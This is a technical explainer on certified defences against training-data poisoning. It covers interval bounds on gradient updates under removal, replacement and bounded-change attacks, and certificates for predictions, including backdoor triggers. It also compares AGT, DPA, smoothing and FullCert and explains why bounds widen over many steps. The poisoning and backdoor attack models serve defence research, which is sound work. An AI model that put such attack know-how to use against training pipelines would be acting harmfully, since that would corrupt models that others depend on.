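Training steps take less than twice as long with bounds on only two of the four tasks. These low ratios are probably partly due to work that takes equally long with or without bounds. The times for handwritten digits include reducing the images to 32 features, and the steering task trains only the last layers of its network. The retinal task also trains only the end of its network, yet its steps take nearly ten times as long with bounds, and the paper doesn't explain why. All of these models are small, so the ratios are a poor guide to how long the bounds would take to compute on a network with wide layers, where the $n^3$ term in CROWN's running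 time would dominate.

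## Bounding a batch update when a few examples are poisoned

A training step averages the gradients of a batch in which the attacker controls at most $n$ examples. The simplest way to bound the average is to take the worst-case interval for each example's gradient under poisoning, add the intervals and divide by the batch size $b$. This bound is sound, but it allows for every example in the batch being poisoned. Sosnin and colleagues use the limit of $n$ poisoned examples to get a narrower interval, with a separate rule for each perturbation model.

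Take one parameter, and write $[\delta_L^{(i)},\delta_U^{(i)}]$ for the interval of example $i$'s gradient when the attacker has not touched that example. Any width comes from the uncertainty that earlier poisoned batches have left in the parameters. Let $\mathrm{SEMax}_a$ be the sum of the $a$ largest numbers in a list and $\mathrm{SEMin}_a$ the sum of the $a$ smallest. (The later account of AGT by Sosnin and colleagues describes the numbers as sorted "by magnitude", but the rules need the sign as well. Between 0.1 and −0.5, the larger is 0.1.)

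In the running example, a batch has four examples with exactly known gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.25, and the attacker may poison one example.

### Removal

If the attacker may only delete examples, then

$$\Delta\theta_L=\frac{1}{b-n}\,\mathrm{SEMin}_{b-n}\{\delta_L^{(i)}\},\qquad \Delta\theta_U=\frac{1}{b-n}\,\mathrm{SEMax}_{b-n}\{\delta_U^{(i)}\}.$$

Deleting the $n$ smallest gradients leaves the highest average that $n$ deletions can produce, and deleting the $n$ largest leaves the lowest. Deleting fewer than $n$ cannot give a more extreme average, because the smallest number in a list is never above the average, so removing it never lowers the average. In the example, deleting −0.1 leaves a mean of $1.1/3\approx0.367$ and deleting 0.5 leaves $0.5/3\approx0.167$, so the interval is $[0.167,0.367]$.

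If earlier poisoning had made each gradient uncertain by 0.05 either way, the interval would widen to $[0.117,0.417]$, and clean examples would contribute to its width too.

### Replacement needs clipping

An attacker who can insert any example can put the mean gradient anywhere, as in the toy model with the numbers 1 to 4, so no finite interval can contain every possible update. With squared error, for example, the gradient for the output bias is $2(\hat y-y)$, so a label of minus one million produces an extreme gradient.

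Sosnin and colleagues therefore clip each example's gradient, entry by entry, to the range $[-\kappa,\kappa]$ before averaging. Training has to clip the clean examples as well, since nobody knows which examples are poisoned. An inserted example can now add at most $\kappa$ to the sum and subtract at most $\kappa$, which gives

$$\Delta\theta_L=\frac1b\Big(\mathrm{SEMin}_{b-n}\{\delta_L^{(i)}\}-n\kappa\Big),\qquad \Delta\theta_U=\frac1b\Big(\mathrm{SEMax}_{b-n}\{\delta_U^{(i)}\}+n\kappa\Big),$$

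where the $\delta$ intervals now refer to clipped gradients. Clipping an interval only requires clipping its two ends. With $\kappa=1$, the upper limit in the example is $(1.1+1)/4=0.525$ and the lower limit is $(0.5-1)/4=-0.125$. The interval contains zero, so the attacker can decide whether the parameter goes up or down. The proof in the original AGT paper prints a sum over all $b$ examples where this formula has the largest $b-n$. That version would give an upper limit of 0.5, which an attacker who replaces −0.1 by 1 exceeds. The theorem itself has the correct sum, so this is probably a misprint.

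With exact gradients, the width of the replacement interval is $2n\kappa/b$ plus the difference between the sums of the $n$ largest and the $n$ smallest gradients, divided by $b$. Since clipped gradients differ by at most $2\kappa$, the width is at most $4n\kappa/b$. One replacement in a batch of 32 can give a width of $0.125\kappa$, while ten replacements in a batch of 10,000 give at most $0.004\kappa$. This is why Sosnin and colleagues use batches of 6,000 to 60,000 examples.

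A smaller $\kappa$ also narrows the interval. With $\kappa=0.3$, the clipped gradients are 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, and the replacement interval is $[0.025,0.275]$, so the attacker can no longer reverse the update. But even without an attack, the update shrinks from 0.25 to 0.175. On retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues report that increasing $\kappa$ raised certified accuracy (the share of test inputs that every model in the parameter bounds provably classifies correctly) and lowered the clean model's accuracy. The formula suggests the reverse, so they probably mean stronger clipping, which is a smaller $\kappa$.

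In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, a single formula covers removal and replacement. If the attacker removes up to $k_r$ examples and adds up to $k_a$, the upper limit is

$$\Delta\theta_U=\frac{1}{b-k_r+k_a}\Big(\mathrm{SEMax}_{b-k_r}\{\delta_U^{(i)}\}+k_a\kappa\Big),$$

and the lower limit is its mirror image. Setting $k_a=0$ gives removal and $k_a=k_r=n$ gives replacement. The formula also settles whether a guarantee against replacement covers removal. Adding a gradient of $\kappa$, the largest possible value, never lowers the average, so the replacement interval always contains the removal interval, provided that training clips in both cases. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, still use the replacement rule, and they use it for additions, removals and substitutions alike.

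### Why clip each entry

Differentially private training usually clips by norm, multiplying any gradient $g$ longer than a limit $C$ by $C/\|g\|_2$, which keeps its direction. With $C=1$, the gradient $(3,4)$ becomes $(0.6,0.8)$, while clipping each entry at 1 gives $(1,1)$, which has a different direction. Norm clipping therefore distorts the update less, but Sosnin and colleagues chose to clip by entry because it suits interval arithmetic better.

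Norm clipping is hard to bound with intervals because the scaling factor depends on every entry. Suppose we clip a gradient to norm 1, and its first entry lies in $[2,4]$ and its second in $[3,5]$. The norm before clipping lies between 3.61 and 6.40, so interval arithmetic puts the clipped first entry in $[0.31,1.11]$. The true range is $[0.37,0.80]$, which is narrower because the numerator and the norm both contain the first entry and interval arithmetic treats them as independent. Clipping each entry separately is exact for intervals. Norm clipping would also limit the total size of an inserted gradient, but a box cannot represent that limit. Each entry of a vector of norm $C$ can be as large as $C$, so the box would have to allow $\pm C$ in every entry at once.

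The certificate for replacement covers only training with clipping, so a model trained without clipping has to be retrained with it to get that certificate. The AGT paper's claim to leave the learning algorithm unchanged therefore holds for removal and bounded changes, but for replacement it holds only if the algorithm already clips in this way.

Clipping is necessary because the replacement examples can take any value. If the inserted images must have pixel values between 0 and 1 and labels from a fixed list, their gradients are finite for any bounded set of parameters, and an interval covering all these gradients could replace $[-\kappa,\kappa]$. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the inserted examples come from a bounded set like this in their solver-based version of the method. With plain intervals, the result would probably be very loose, since the input interval would have to contain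 every possible image.

### Bounded changes

When the attacker may only alter examples within fixed limits, each example needs another interval, $[\tilde\delta_L^{(i)},\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}]$, which contains its gradient under every allowed change to its input and label. The difference $\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}$ is the most that poisoning example $i$ can add to the upper limit. The rule adds up the clean limits and then the $n$ largest increments:

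$$\Delta\theta_U=\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i=1}^b\delta_U^{(i)}+\mathrm{SEMax}_n\{\tilde\delta_U^{(i)}-\delta_U^{(i)}\}\Big),$$

$$\Delta\theta_L=\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i=1}^b\delta_L^{(i)}+\mathrm{SEMin}_n\{\tilde\delta_L^{(i)}-\delta_L^{(i)}\}\Big).$$

If $n$ examples are poisoned, the sum of the gradients is at most the sum of the poisoned upper bounds for those examples and the clean upper bounds for the rest. This total is largest when the poisoned examples are the $n$ whose upper bounds increase most under poisoning. Poisoning doesn't change the batch size, so the rule divides by $b$. The rule works without clipping because the limits on the attacker already keep the gradients finite.

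Suppose the allowed changes in the running example have the following effects:

| Clean gradient | Range if poisoned | Largest increase | Largest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | [0.1, 0.35] | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | [0.35, 0.45] | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −0.1 | [−0.3, 0] | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | [0.4, 0.55] | 0.05 | 0.1 |

With $n=1$, the upper limit is $(1+0.15)/4=0.2875$ and the lower limit is $(1-0.2)/4=0.2$. Poisoning all four examples would give the interval $[0.1375,0.3375]$, which is more than twice as wide.

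On a toy dataset of 3,000 points in the plane, Sosnin and colleagues compared bounds for removal, input changes, label changes, and replacement. Removal gave the tightest bounds and replacement the loosest. They explain that the removal rule uses only gradient intervals of examples in the batch, while the other rules must also allow for gradients that an attacker might create.

### A separate worst case for every parameter

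A model has many parameters, and the rules treat each one on its own. This is an over-approximation, because the examples whose removal raises one parameter's gradient most are rarely the ones that do so for another. Suppose four examples have these gradients for two parameters:

| Example | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 |

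The first average can reach 0.367 if C is removed, and the second can reach 0.367 if B is removed. The box therefore contains $(0.367,0.367)$, but reaching that point would require removing both, and the budget allows only one removal. Removing C alone gives $(0.367,0.2)$, and removing B alone gives $(0.2,0.367)$. The sum of the two averages can range from 0.433 to 0.567, but the box allows 0.333 to 0.733, a range three times as wide.

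The replacement rule also adds a gradient that no single example could produce. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a weight beyond the first layer is the error signal of the unit it feeds times an activation that is never negative. For a single example, the gradients of all the weights feeding one unit therefore cannot have opposite signs. The rule still allows an inserted example to contribute $+\kappa$ to the gradient of one of these weights and $-\kappa$ to that of another. Solver-based methods can remove this mismatch by choosing the poisoned examples jointly for all parameters, but they need much more computation.

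### What the budget covers

The rules apply to one batch, and the algorithm allows up to $n$ poisoned examples in the batch at every step. The certificate therefore covers every dataset in the perturbation model for which no batch contains more than $n$ poisoned examples in any epoch (a full pass through the data). A dataset with at most $n$ poisoned examples in total always meets this condition, but one with $n+1$ may not, because all of them could be in the same batch. If the locations of the poisoned examples are unknown, the guarantee therefore covers up to $n$ poisoned examples in the whole dataset, the same number as for one batch.

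The household electricity data has 2,049,280 examples, so one pass through it in batches of 10,000 takes 205 batches. With $n=100$, the certificate covers up to 20,500 poisoned examples, but only if no batch has more than 100. With $n=10{,}000$, the attacker may change every example, and Sosnin and colleagues still obtained informative bounds on the model's error because each change had to be small.

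If the attacker can poison only $n$ examples in the whole dataset, allowing $n$ poisoned examples in every batch makes the bounds looser than necessary. An attacker who uses all $n$ in the first batch has none left for the next, but the algorithm does not track how many have been used. If gradients did not depend on the parameters, the poison could shift the final parameters only as much as it can in one step, but after 205 steps the bounds would allow up to 205 such shifts.

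Using the whole dataset as one batch makes the two budgets equal but does not remove the problem. Sosnin and colleagues trained on handwritten digits this way, taking three steps on all 60,000 images. A real attacker poisons the same images in all three steps, but the rules allow the worst-case set to change from step to step.

The fresh budget does have one use. The removal rule assumes that a deleted example leaves a gap and that all other examples stay in their batches. A training program might instead close the gap by moving later examples forward, so that every later batch loses up to $n$ examples at one end and gains up to $n$ at the other. The removal rule does not cover this, but in a single epoch with the same number of steps, the replacement rule does, because it allows $n$ replacements in every batch.

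### If the poison is spread at random

An attacker who does not know the order of the data cannot deliberately put all the poisoned examples in one batch. For this case, Sosnin and colleagues suggest a probabilistic guarantee. If the poisoned examples spread uniformly over the batches, we can calculate a number of poisoned examples that no batch is likely to exceed and use it as $n$.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 training examples are poisoned and each batch has 1,000 examples. A batch then contains one poisoned example on average. The chance that a given batch contains more than six is about 0.00007, so the chance that any of the 100 batches does is below 1%. Running the algorithm with $n=6$ therefore gives a certificate against 100 poisoned examples that holds with more than 99% probability over the shuffle. A deterministic certificate would need $n=100$, which makes the $n\kappa$ term almost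 17 times as large. If training reshuffles the data for each of ten epochs, there are 1,000 batches, and the chance that any of them contains more than seven poisoned examples is below 1%, so $n=7$ is enough.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't know or influence the shuffle, but AGT usually assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the order of the data.

A deterministic bound is still possible if the order is unknown. The original AGT paper suggests taking the extreme gradients over the entire dataset instead of over each batch. In the running example, any batch of two drawn from the four examples has a mean between 0.05 and 0.45, even without poison. The bounds then have to contain every possible shuffle as well as every attack, so they will usually be much wider.

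### The update and the complete algorithm

Once the average gradient has an interval, the new parameter bounds are

$$\theta_L\leftarrow\theta_L-\alpha\,\Delta\theta_U,\qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-\alpha\,\Delta\theta_L.$$

Because the update subtracts the gradient, the gradient's upper bound gives the parameter's lower bound, and its lower bound gives the parameter's upper bound. Starting from $\theta=1$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the replacement interval $[-0.125,0.525]$ gives new parameter bounds of $[0.9475,1.0125]$, and clean training gives 0.975.

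The bounds are valid by induction. Before training, they contain only the initial parameters, which are the same for every dataset, and each update keeps the bounds valid.

The algorithm trains the ordinary model alongside the bounds:

```text
input:  initial parameters θ0; batches B_1, ..., B_T in a fixed order;
        learning rates α_1, ..., α_T; budget n; perturbation model;
        clipping level κ (for replacement)

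θ ← θ0                          # ordinary training
lo ← θ0;  hi ← θ0               # parameter bounds

for t = 1, ..., T:
    b ← size of B_t;  m ← min(n, b)      # removal requires n < b

    for each example i in B_t:
        g[i] ← gradient at θ
        [gL[i], gU[i]] ← bounds on the gradient
                         for all parameters in [lo, hi]
        if bounded change:
            [pL[i], pU[i]] ← bounds on the gradient for all parameters
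                             in [lo, hi] and all allowed changes to i
        if replacement:
            clip g[i], gL[i] and gU[i] to [−κ, κ], entry by entry

    for each parameter separately:
        if removal:
            dL ← (sum of the b−m smallest gL[i]) / (b−m)
            dU ← (sum of the b−m largest  gU[i]) / (b−m)
        if replacement:
            dL ← (sum of the b−m smallest gL[i] − m·κ) / b
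            dU ← (sum of the b−m largest  gU[i] + m·κ) / b
        if bounded change:
            dL ← (sum of all gL[i]
                  + sum of the m smallest pL[i] − gL[i]) / b
            dU ← (sum of all gU[i]
                  + sum of the m largest  pU[i] − gU[i]) / b

    θ  ← θ  − α_t · (mean of all g[i])
    lo ← lo − α_t · dU
    hi ← hi − α_t · dL

return θ, [lo, hi]
```

Finding the largest or smallest entries takes time proportional to $b$ for each parameter, and a GPU can do this for many parameters at once. The program can process a large batch in pieces, without storing every gradient interval. For removal, it can keep a running sum of the upper limits and the $n$ smallest seen so far, then subtract those $n$ from the sum at the end. The same method works for the lower limits and for the other rules.

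## From parameter bounds to guarantees about predictions

When training ends, the algorithm returns an interval for each parameter. To bound the logits for a new input, we run the input through the network with the same interval forward pass we used in training. This gives an interval $[\hat y_j^L,\hat y_j^U]$ for the logit of each class $j$. Every model within the parameter bounds computes a logit in this interval.

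### Stable and correct predictions

Suppose the clean model predicts class $c$. If

$$\hat y_c^L>\hat y_j^U\quad\text{for every other class } j,$$

then every model in the parameter bounds predicts $c$ as well. Sosnin and colleagues call such a prediction certified stable. If $c$ is also the true label, the prediction is certified correct. A wrong prediction can be certified stable too, in which case no allowed attack can change the mistake. Certified accuracy counts only the certified-correct predictions, so it can never exceed the clean model's accuracy. (Sosnin and colleagues print the condition with $\ge$, which also admits ties. The strict inequality avoids having to ask how the program breaks them.)

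The small network from the worked example shows how the test can fail. After one training step, its weights lay in $w_1\in[1.0405,1.0605]$ and $w_2\in[0.581,0.621]$. Suppose we use it as a classifier that predicts "yes" when the output is above 0.5. The last column is for an attacker who can also move the test input by up to 0.1.

| Input | Output interval | True range | Output interval if the input may move by 0.1 |
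|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | [0.605, 0.659] | [0.629, 0.630] | [0.544, 0.724] |
| 0.9 | [0.544, 0.593] | [0.566, 0.567] | [0.484, 0.659] |
| 0.8 | [0.484, 0.527] | [0.503, 0.504] | [0.423, 0.593] |

For a fixed test input, the method certifies "yes" for 1.0 and 0.9. For 0.8, every model that training could actually produce also answers "yes", but the method can't certify this because the interval contains 0.5.

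Comparing separate logit intervals can lose further certificates. Suppose a hidden unit $z$ lies in $[0.9,1.1]$ and the two logits are $1.2z$ and $z$. Their intervals, $[1.08,1.32]$ and $[0.9,1.1]$, overlap, so the test fails. But the first class always wins, because the difference between the logits is $0.2z$, which is at least 0.18. The framework of Sosnin and colleagues can bound any linear combination of logits, and bounding this difference directly certifies the prediction. For a linear model with a known input, the two methods give the same result because the logits have no weights in common.

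### Bounding the success of an attack

The same output intervals bound each attack goal. For an untargeted attack, the bound on the average loss over $k$ test inputs is

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathcal L\big(f(x^{(i)},\theta),y^{(i)}\big)\;\le\;\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathcal L\big(f(x^{(i)},\theta),y^{(i)}\big).$$

In the toy network, an input of 1 with label 1 has a squared error of 0.137 under the clean model and at most 0.156 under any model whose parameters lie within the bounds.

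For a targeted attack, we compute the fraction of inputs whose output interval does not lie entirely within the safe set $S$. The attacker's success rate is at most this fraction. If $S$ contains only the true label, the remaining fraction is the certified accuracy.

Both bounds allow a different worst-case model for each input, but a real attack produces one model for all inputs. Suppose a test set has five inputs, each broken by a different attack, and no attack breaks more than one. The certified accuracy is then zero, while the accuracy under any real attack is at least 80%. Collective certificates consider all the inputs together and can close some of this gap, but they take more computation. Sosnin and colleagues certify each input separately.

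In a backdoor attack the test input changes too. If $V(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ that a trigger could produce, the score is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\mathbb 1\big[\exists\,x^*\in V(x^{(i)}):\; f(x^*,\theta)\notin S(x^{(i)},y^{(i)})\big].$$

To bound it, we start the forward pass from an interval that contains $V(x)$ instead of from $x$ itself. The last column of the table gives the results. The input 1.0 keeps its certificate and 0.9 loses it.

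A backdoor certificate can fail for reasons unrelated to poisoning. If an attacker lowers the input 0.8 to 0.7, even the clean model outputs 0.441, which is a "no". The score counts this as a successful attack because the original dataset is one of the allowed datasets. On retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues found that test-time changes of 0.009 pushed certified accuracy below 50% even without poisoned data.

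The certificate also covers only triggers inside $V(x)$. If $V(x)$ allows only small changes to each pixel, the certificate covers a faint pattern over the whole image but not a traffic cone, which changes some pixels by a large amount.

Lorenz and colleagues include test-time changes in all of FullCert's certificates. In both training and testing, they allowed changes of up to 0.001 per feature on a toy dataset of points in the plane and up to 0.0001 per pixel on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. Models trained from scratch reached certified accuracies of 75% on the points and 60% on the digits. The 60% is low, since guessing would be right about half the time and ordinary networks separate these two digits almost perfectly. Certified accuracy was higher when they first trained the model on 100 clean examples, but the guarantee then holds only if those examples really are clean.

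If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image differ by about 0.004, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.0001 could not change a stored pixel by even one level.

### Voting and smoothing

Other certified defences avoid following the parameters through training. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the data into $k$ parts and train a separate network on each. A hash function, which computes a number from the example alone, decides which part an example belongs to. For images they simply add up the pixel values. The networks then vote on each test input. Inserting or deleting one example changes the data of only one network, so it can change at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If $v_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the prediction is safe against

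$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{v_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(v_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. The indicator is there because the smaller class number wins a tie.

Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 networks vote for the digit 7 and 700 vote for 1, the runner-up. Then $\rho=\lfloor(2000-701)/2\rfloor=649$. After 649 votes switch from 7 to 1, the count is 1,351 to 1,349, and one more switch would produce a tie, which is broken in favor of 1. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the guarantee covers only 324 replacements.

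If the attacker can change only labels, the hash can ignore them, so a flipped label counts as one change. Each network can also learn from all the images without their labels, so only the labels need to be divided among the networks. Levine and Feizi call this version SS-DPA. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten training digits, it certified at least half of the test images against more than 600 flipped labels, with a clean accuracy above 93%.

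Plain DPA certified half of the images against more than 500 arbitrary insertions or deletions on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Dividing the data hurts performance badly when each network needs many examples to learn the task.

Randomized smoothing uses noise instead. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) train many classifiers on randomly flipped labels and predict by majority vote. Suppose there are two classes and the noise flips each label with probability 0.4. One poisoned flip then changes the probability of any particular set of noisy labels by a factor of $0.6/0.4=1.5$. If 99% of the classifiers agree, nine poisoned flips can raise the other class's share from 1% to at most $1.5^9\%\approx38\%$, so the majority vote doesn't change.

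Rosenfeld and colleagues use linear models, so they can calculate the consensus exactly without training a large ensemble. Their guarantee is therefore deterministic, but it covers only linear models and label flips. Levine and Feizi report that the method's clean accuracy on MNIST is below 60% and that it certifies most test images against fewer than 200 flips.

### The comparison on handwritten digits

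Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT with both methods on MNIST when the attacker can only flip labels. They first reduced each image to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the images vary most. This step does not use labels, so the attacker cannot affect it. They then trained their model on these numbers while computing bounds on its parameters.

AGT certified higher accuracy than randomized smoothing when the number of flips was small, and lower accuracy when it was larger. It never certified higher accuracy than DPA, but it took only a few seconds, while Sosnin and colleagues put the training time for DPA's 3,000 networks at 0.4 minutes each, or about 20 hours in total. Training the networks in parallel would shorten this, but DPA would still have to store all 3,000 and run them for every prediction.

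The comparison mixes differences between certification methods with differences between models. Sosnin and colleagues copied the DPA and smoothing curves from the original papers, and the DPA curve comes from a figure that shows SS-DPA. The SS-DPA networks were larger than the AGT model and had learned from all the unlabelled images, whereas AGT used only a linear model on 32 features. Some of the gap probably comes from this difference.

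The methods also certify different things. AGT certifies a single model and the training run that produced it, with no change to training except the clipping that replacement attacks require. Sosnin and colleagues describe their goal as analysing existing algorithms, so AGT can also be used to test how sensitive another defence is to poisoning. DPA certifies the vote of an ensemble built for the purpose, so its guarantee does not apply to a model already trained on the whole dataset. Because DPA does not depend on what happens inside each network, it works with any architecture and any number of training steps, provided that training is deterministic.

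DPA gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes every example slightly, because this affects every part of the data and could change every vote. AGT and FullCert can give guarantees against such an attack if the changes are small enough.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that DPA's guarantee extends to backdoor triggers that would fail against an ensemble trained on clean data. The defender has to assume that the trigger would fail, whereas AGT includes the trigger in its bounds and checks it.

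### Partition methods since then

DPA assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a network's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many flips each network can withstand. Their method, EnsembleCert, then finds which votes an attacker could change to alter the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips.

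Suppose there are two classes and five networks vote four to one. An attacker has to change two votes to change the prediction, so DPA certifies one flip. If changing the votes of the four majority networks takes 5, 6, 8 and 9 flips respectively, the smallest successful attack takes $5+6=11$ flips, and the certificate rises from one flip to ten. With more classes and networks there are many possible combinations, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm finds the smallest attack.

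On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert with only 10 parts certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median test image than DPA's rule did with 1,000 parts. Dividing the data into very small parts may therefore be less necessary than DPA suggested. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate exactly how many flips each network withstands by treating it as infinitely wide, because such a network trains like a kernel method, a simpler kind of model that compares each input with the training examples. The guarantee is exact for the infinite network, but the networks used in practice are finite.

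For finite networks they apply the parameter bounds of Sosnin and colleagues to each part. A lower bound on the number of flips a network withstands, such as five, is enough, since underestimating that number only makes the final certificate smaller. Voting benefits from many parts, but more parts leave fewer images in each, and parameter bounds need large batches to stay narrow. Splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into ten parts leaves 5,000 in each, whereas splitting MNIST into 3,000 parts leaves only 20.

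Mohgaonkar and colleagues write that parameter bounds become vacuous after a few training steps, especially with many classes, and that Sosnin and colleagues tested them only on small fully connected networks. The objection about many classes fits the MNIST result. The claim about the networks tested is slightly too strong, because Sosnin and colleagues also used convolutional networks, although they trained only the final layers with bounds.

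*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition-based voting beyond images to graphs, such as networks of linked documents, where examples are not independent. It divides only the labels or links that an attacker may have altered and assigns each to exactly one part, so one poisoned link still changes at most one vote.

### FullCert and BagFlip

BagFlip (Zhang et al., 2022) is closer to FullCert's aim because it covers changes to training and test data together. It trains 1,000 models on random samples of the data with random noise and takes their consensus. Lorenz and colleagues compared the two methods, and each gave useful guarantees against the kind of change it was designed for but not against the other kind.

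BagFlip limits how many features or labels the attacker may change but not the size of each change, while FullCert limits the size of each change but lets the attacker change every feature. Turning one black pixel white is a small attack under BagFlip's limit but far exceeds FullCert's. Changing all 784 pixels of every image by 0.0001 is within FullCert's limit but changes far more features than BagFlip allows. Since neither set of attacks contains the other, a higher certified accuracy for one method would not show that it protects better.

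The guarantees also differ in kind, since BagFlip's hold with high probability and FullCert's hold with certainty. BagFlip certifies an ensemble, whose predictions may differ from those of a normally trained model, while FullCert certifies the normally trained model. FullCert also accepts continuous features, whereas BagFlip works only with features that take a fixed set of values. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that both approaches are worth pursuing.

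### What a certificate leaves out

The definitions describe an attacker who starts from clean data, but the defender usually has only the poisoned data. If a replacement attack changed at most $n$ examples, restoring the originals also changes at most $n$ examples, so a certificate computed from the poisoned data covers the clean dataset. A prediction certified as stable is therefore the one that clean data would have produced. The same argument applies to bounded changes, which can also be reversed.

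A removal certificate gives no protection against an attacker who deleted examples before the defender saw the data. The clean dataset is then larger than the one the defender has, and the certificate covers only smaller datasets. The defender would need a certificate for additions, which requires clipping.

A certificate also applies only to one random seed and one data order. Lorenz and colleagues trained small networks on the toy dataset with ten seeds each. When the attacker could move each feature by 0.0001, the average certified accuracy was 83.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. At 0.01, the average was 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so a result from a single seed could be misleading.

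Data order is easier to control. DPA assigns each example to a part based on that example alone and sorts each part before training, so deleting one example cannot move the others to different parts. Assigning examples to batches by a hash would give the same protection, and the removal rule would then apply exactly.

A learning rate that an engineer chose by comparing runs is harder to cover. One sound remedy is to fix the list of candidate learning rates in advance, compute parameter bounds for each, and certify a prediction only if the bounds for every candidate certify the same class. Five candidates take five times the computation. The choice of when to stop training takes less computation to cover, since a single run already produces bounds at every step and the defender only has to check the prediction at each possible stopping point.

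Floating-point rounding matters most when the winning logit's lower limit is barely above the runner-up's upper limit, because a tiny error could reverse the comparison. Rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up would make the program as sound as the proof. Requiring the two limits to differ by at least a small margin is simpler and would catch most errors, but it would not guarantee soundness.

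## Why the bounds widen over many training steps

The worked example trained a small network for one step. Real training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one starts from the parameter bounds that the previous step produced. Excess width in those bounds widens the next gradient interval, which widens the next parameter bounds, so the excess can grow exponentially. The calculations below are illustrations, not experiments. They show how fast the bounds widen for losses simple enough that the true reachable set is easy to calculate.

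### Subtraction never narrows an interval

Write $r_t$ for the radius (half the width) of a parameter's interval after step $t$, and $\rho_t$ for the radius of the average gradient's interval at that step. The update rule gives

$$r_t=\tfrac12\Big[(\theta_U-\alpha\,\Delta\theta_L)-(\theta_L-\alpha\,\Delta\theta_U)\Big]=r_{t-1}+\alpha\rho_t.$$

A radius is never negative, so the parameter interval grows at every step where the gradient is uncertain, and it never shrinks. This happens even when gradient descent moves every possible model towards the same point. Lorenz and colleagues identify this growth as one of the two main obstacles to training with interval bounds.

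The bounds widen because of the same dependency problem. The gradient depends on the parameter, but the subtraction treats the two as independent, so it combines the lowest possible parameter with a gradient that only the highest possible parameter could have.

Take a model with one parameter $\theta$, one training number $x$ and the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The attacker may move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ either way, the learning rate is 0.1, and we know the starting value of $\theta$ exactly. The gradient is $\theta-x$, so the true update is

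$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-0.1(\theta_{t-1}-x)=0.9\,\theta_{t-1}+0.1\,x.$$

Each step shrinks the existing uncertainty by a tenth and adds at most $0.1\epsilon$. The true radius after $t$ steps is therefore $\epsilon(1-0.9^t)$, which never reaches $\epsilon$. Interval arithmetic first bounds the gradient, whose radius is $r_{t-1}+\epsilon$, and then subtracts:

$$r_t=r_{t-1}+0.1(r_{t-1}+\epsilon)=1.1\,r_{t-1}+0.1\,\epsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_t=\epsilon(1.1^t-1).$$

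| Steps | True radius | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1ε | 0.1ε |
| 10 | 0.65ε | 1.6ε |
| 20 | 0.88ε | 5.7ε |
| 50 | 0.99ε | 116ε |
| 100 | just under ε | 13,780ε |

After 100 steps, the true width is just under $2\epsilon$, but the interval's width is $2\epsilon(1.1^{100}-1)$, or about $27{,}600\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the interval is almost 28 wide, although no attack can move the parameter by more than 0.001.

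The factor of 1.1 would be correct if the loss curved downwards, as $-\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$ does. The true update would then be $1.1\,\theta-0.1\,x$, and two runs that began close together would move apart by 10% per step. Interval subtraction therefore widens the bounds near a minimum as much as near an equally sharp maximum. A neural network's loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so some of the growth in its bounds can reflect real divergence between runs.

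With one parameter, we can avoid this widening by writing the update as $0.9\,\theta+0.1\,x$ before applying interval arithmetic. Each variable then appears only once, so the bounds are exact.

### A box can grow even when every step is exact

With several parameters, computing each step exactly is not enough. Consider a bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac12\theta^\top H\theta$ with its minimum at zero, where $H$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives):

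$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.9\\0.9&1&0.9\\0.9&0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-0.1H=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.09&-0.09\\-0.09&0.9&-0.09\\-0.09&-0.09&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient is $H\theta$, so a step with learning rate 0.1 multiplies the parameters by the matrix on the right. Suppose earlier poisoning has left each parameter somewhere in $[-1,1]$ and all later data are clean. Training converges from every point of this cube, because each step multiplies the parameters by 0.72 along the direction in which all three are equal and by 0.99 in every perpendicular direction.

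The smallest box around the new set is nevertheless larger than the cube. The first parameter becomes $0.9\theta_1-0.09\theta_2-0.09\theta_3$, which equals 1.08 at the corner $(1,-1,-1)$. By symmetry, every parameter can reach $\pm1.08$, so a sound box needs a radius of at least 1.08.

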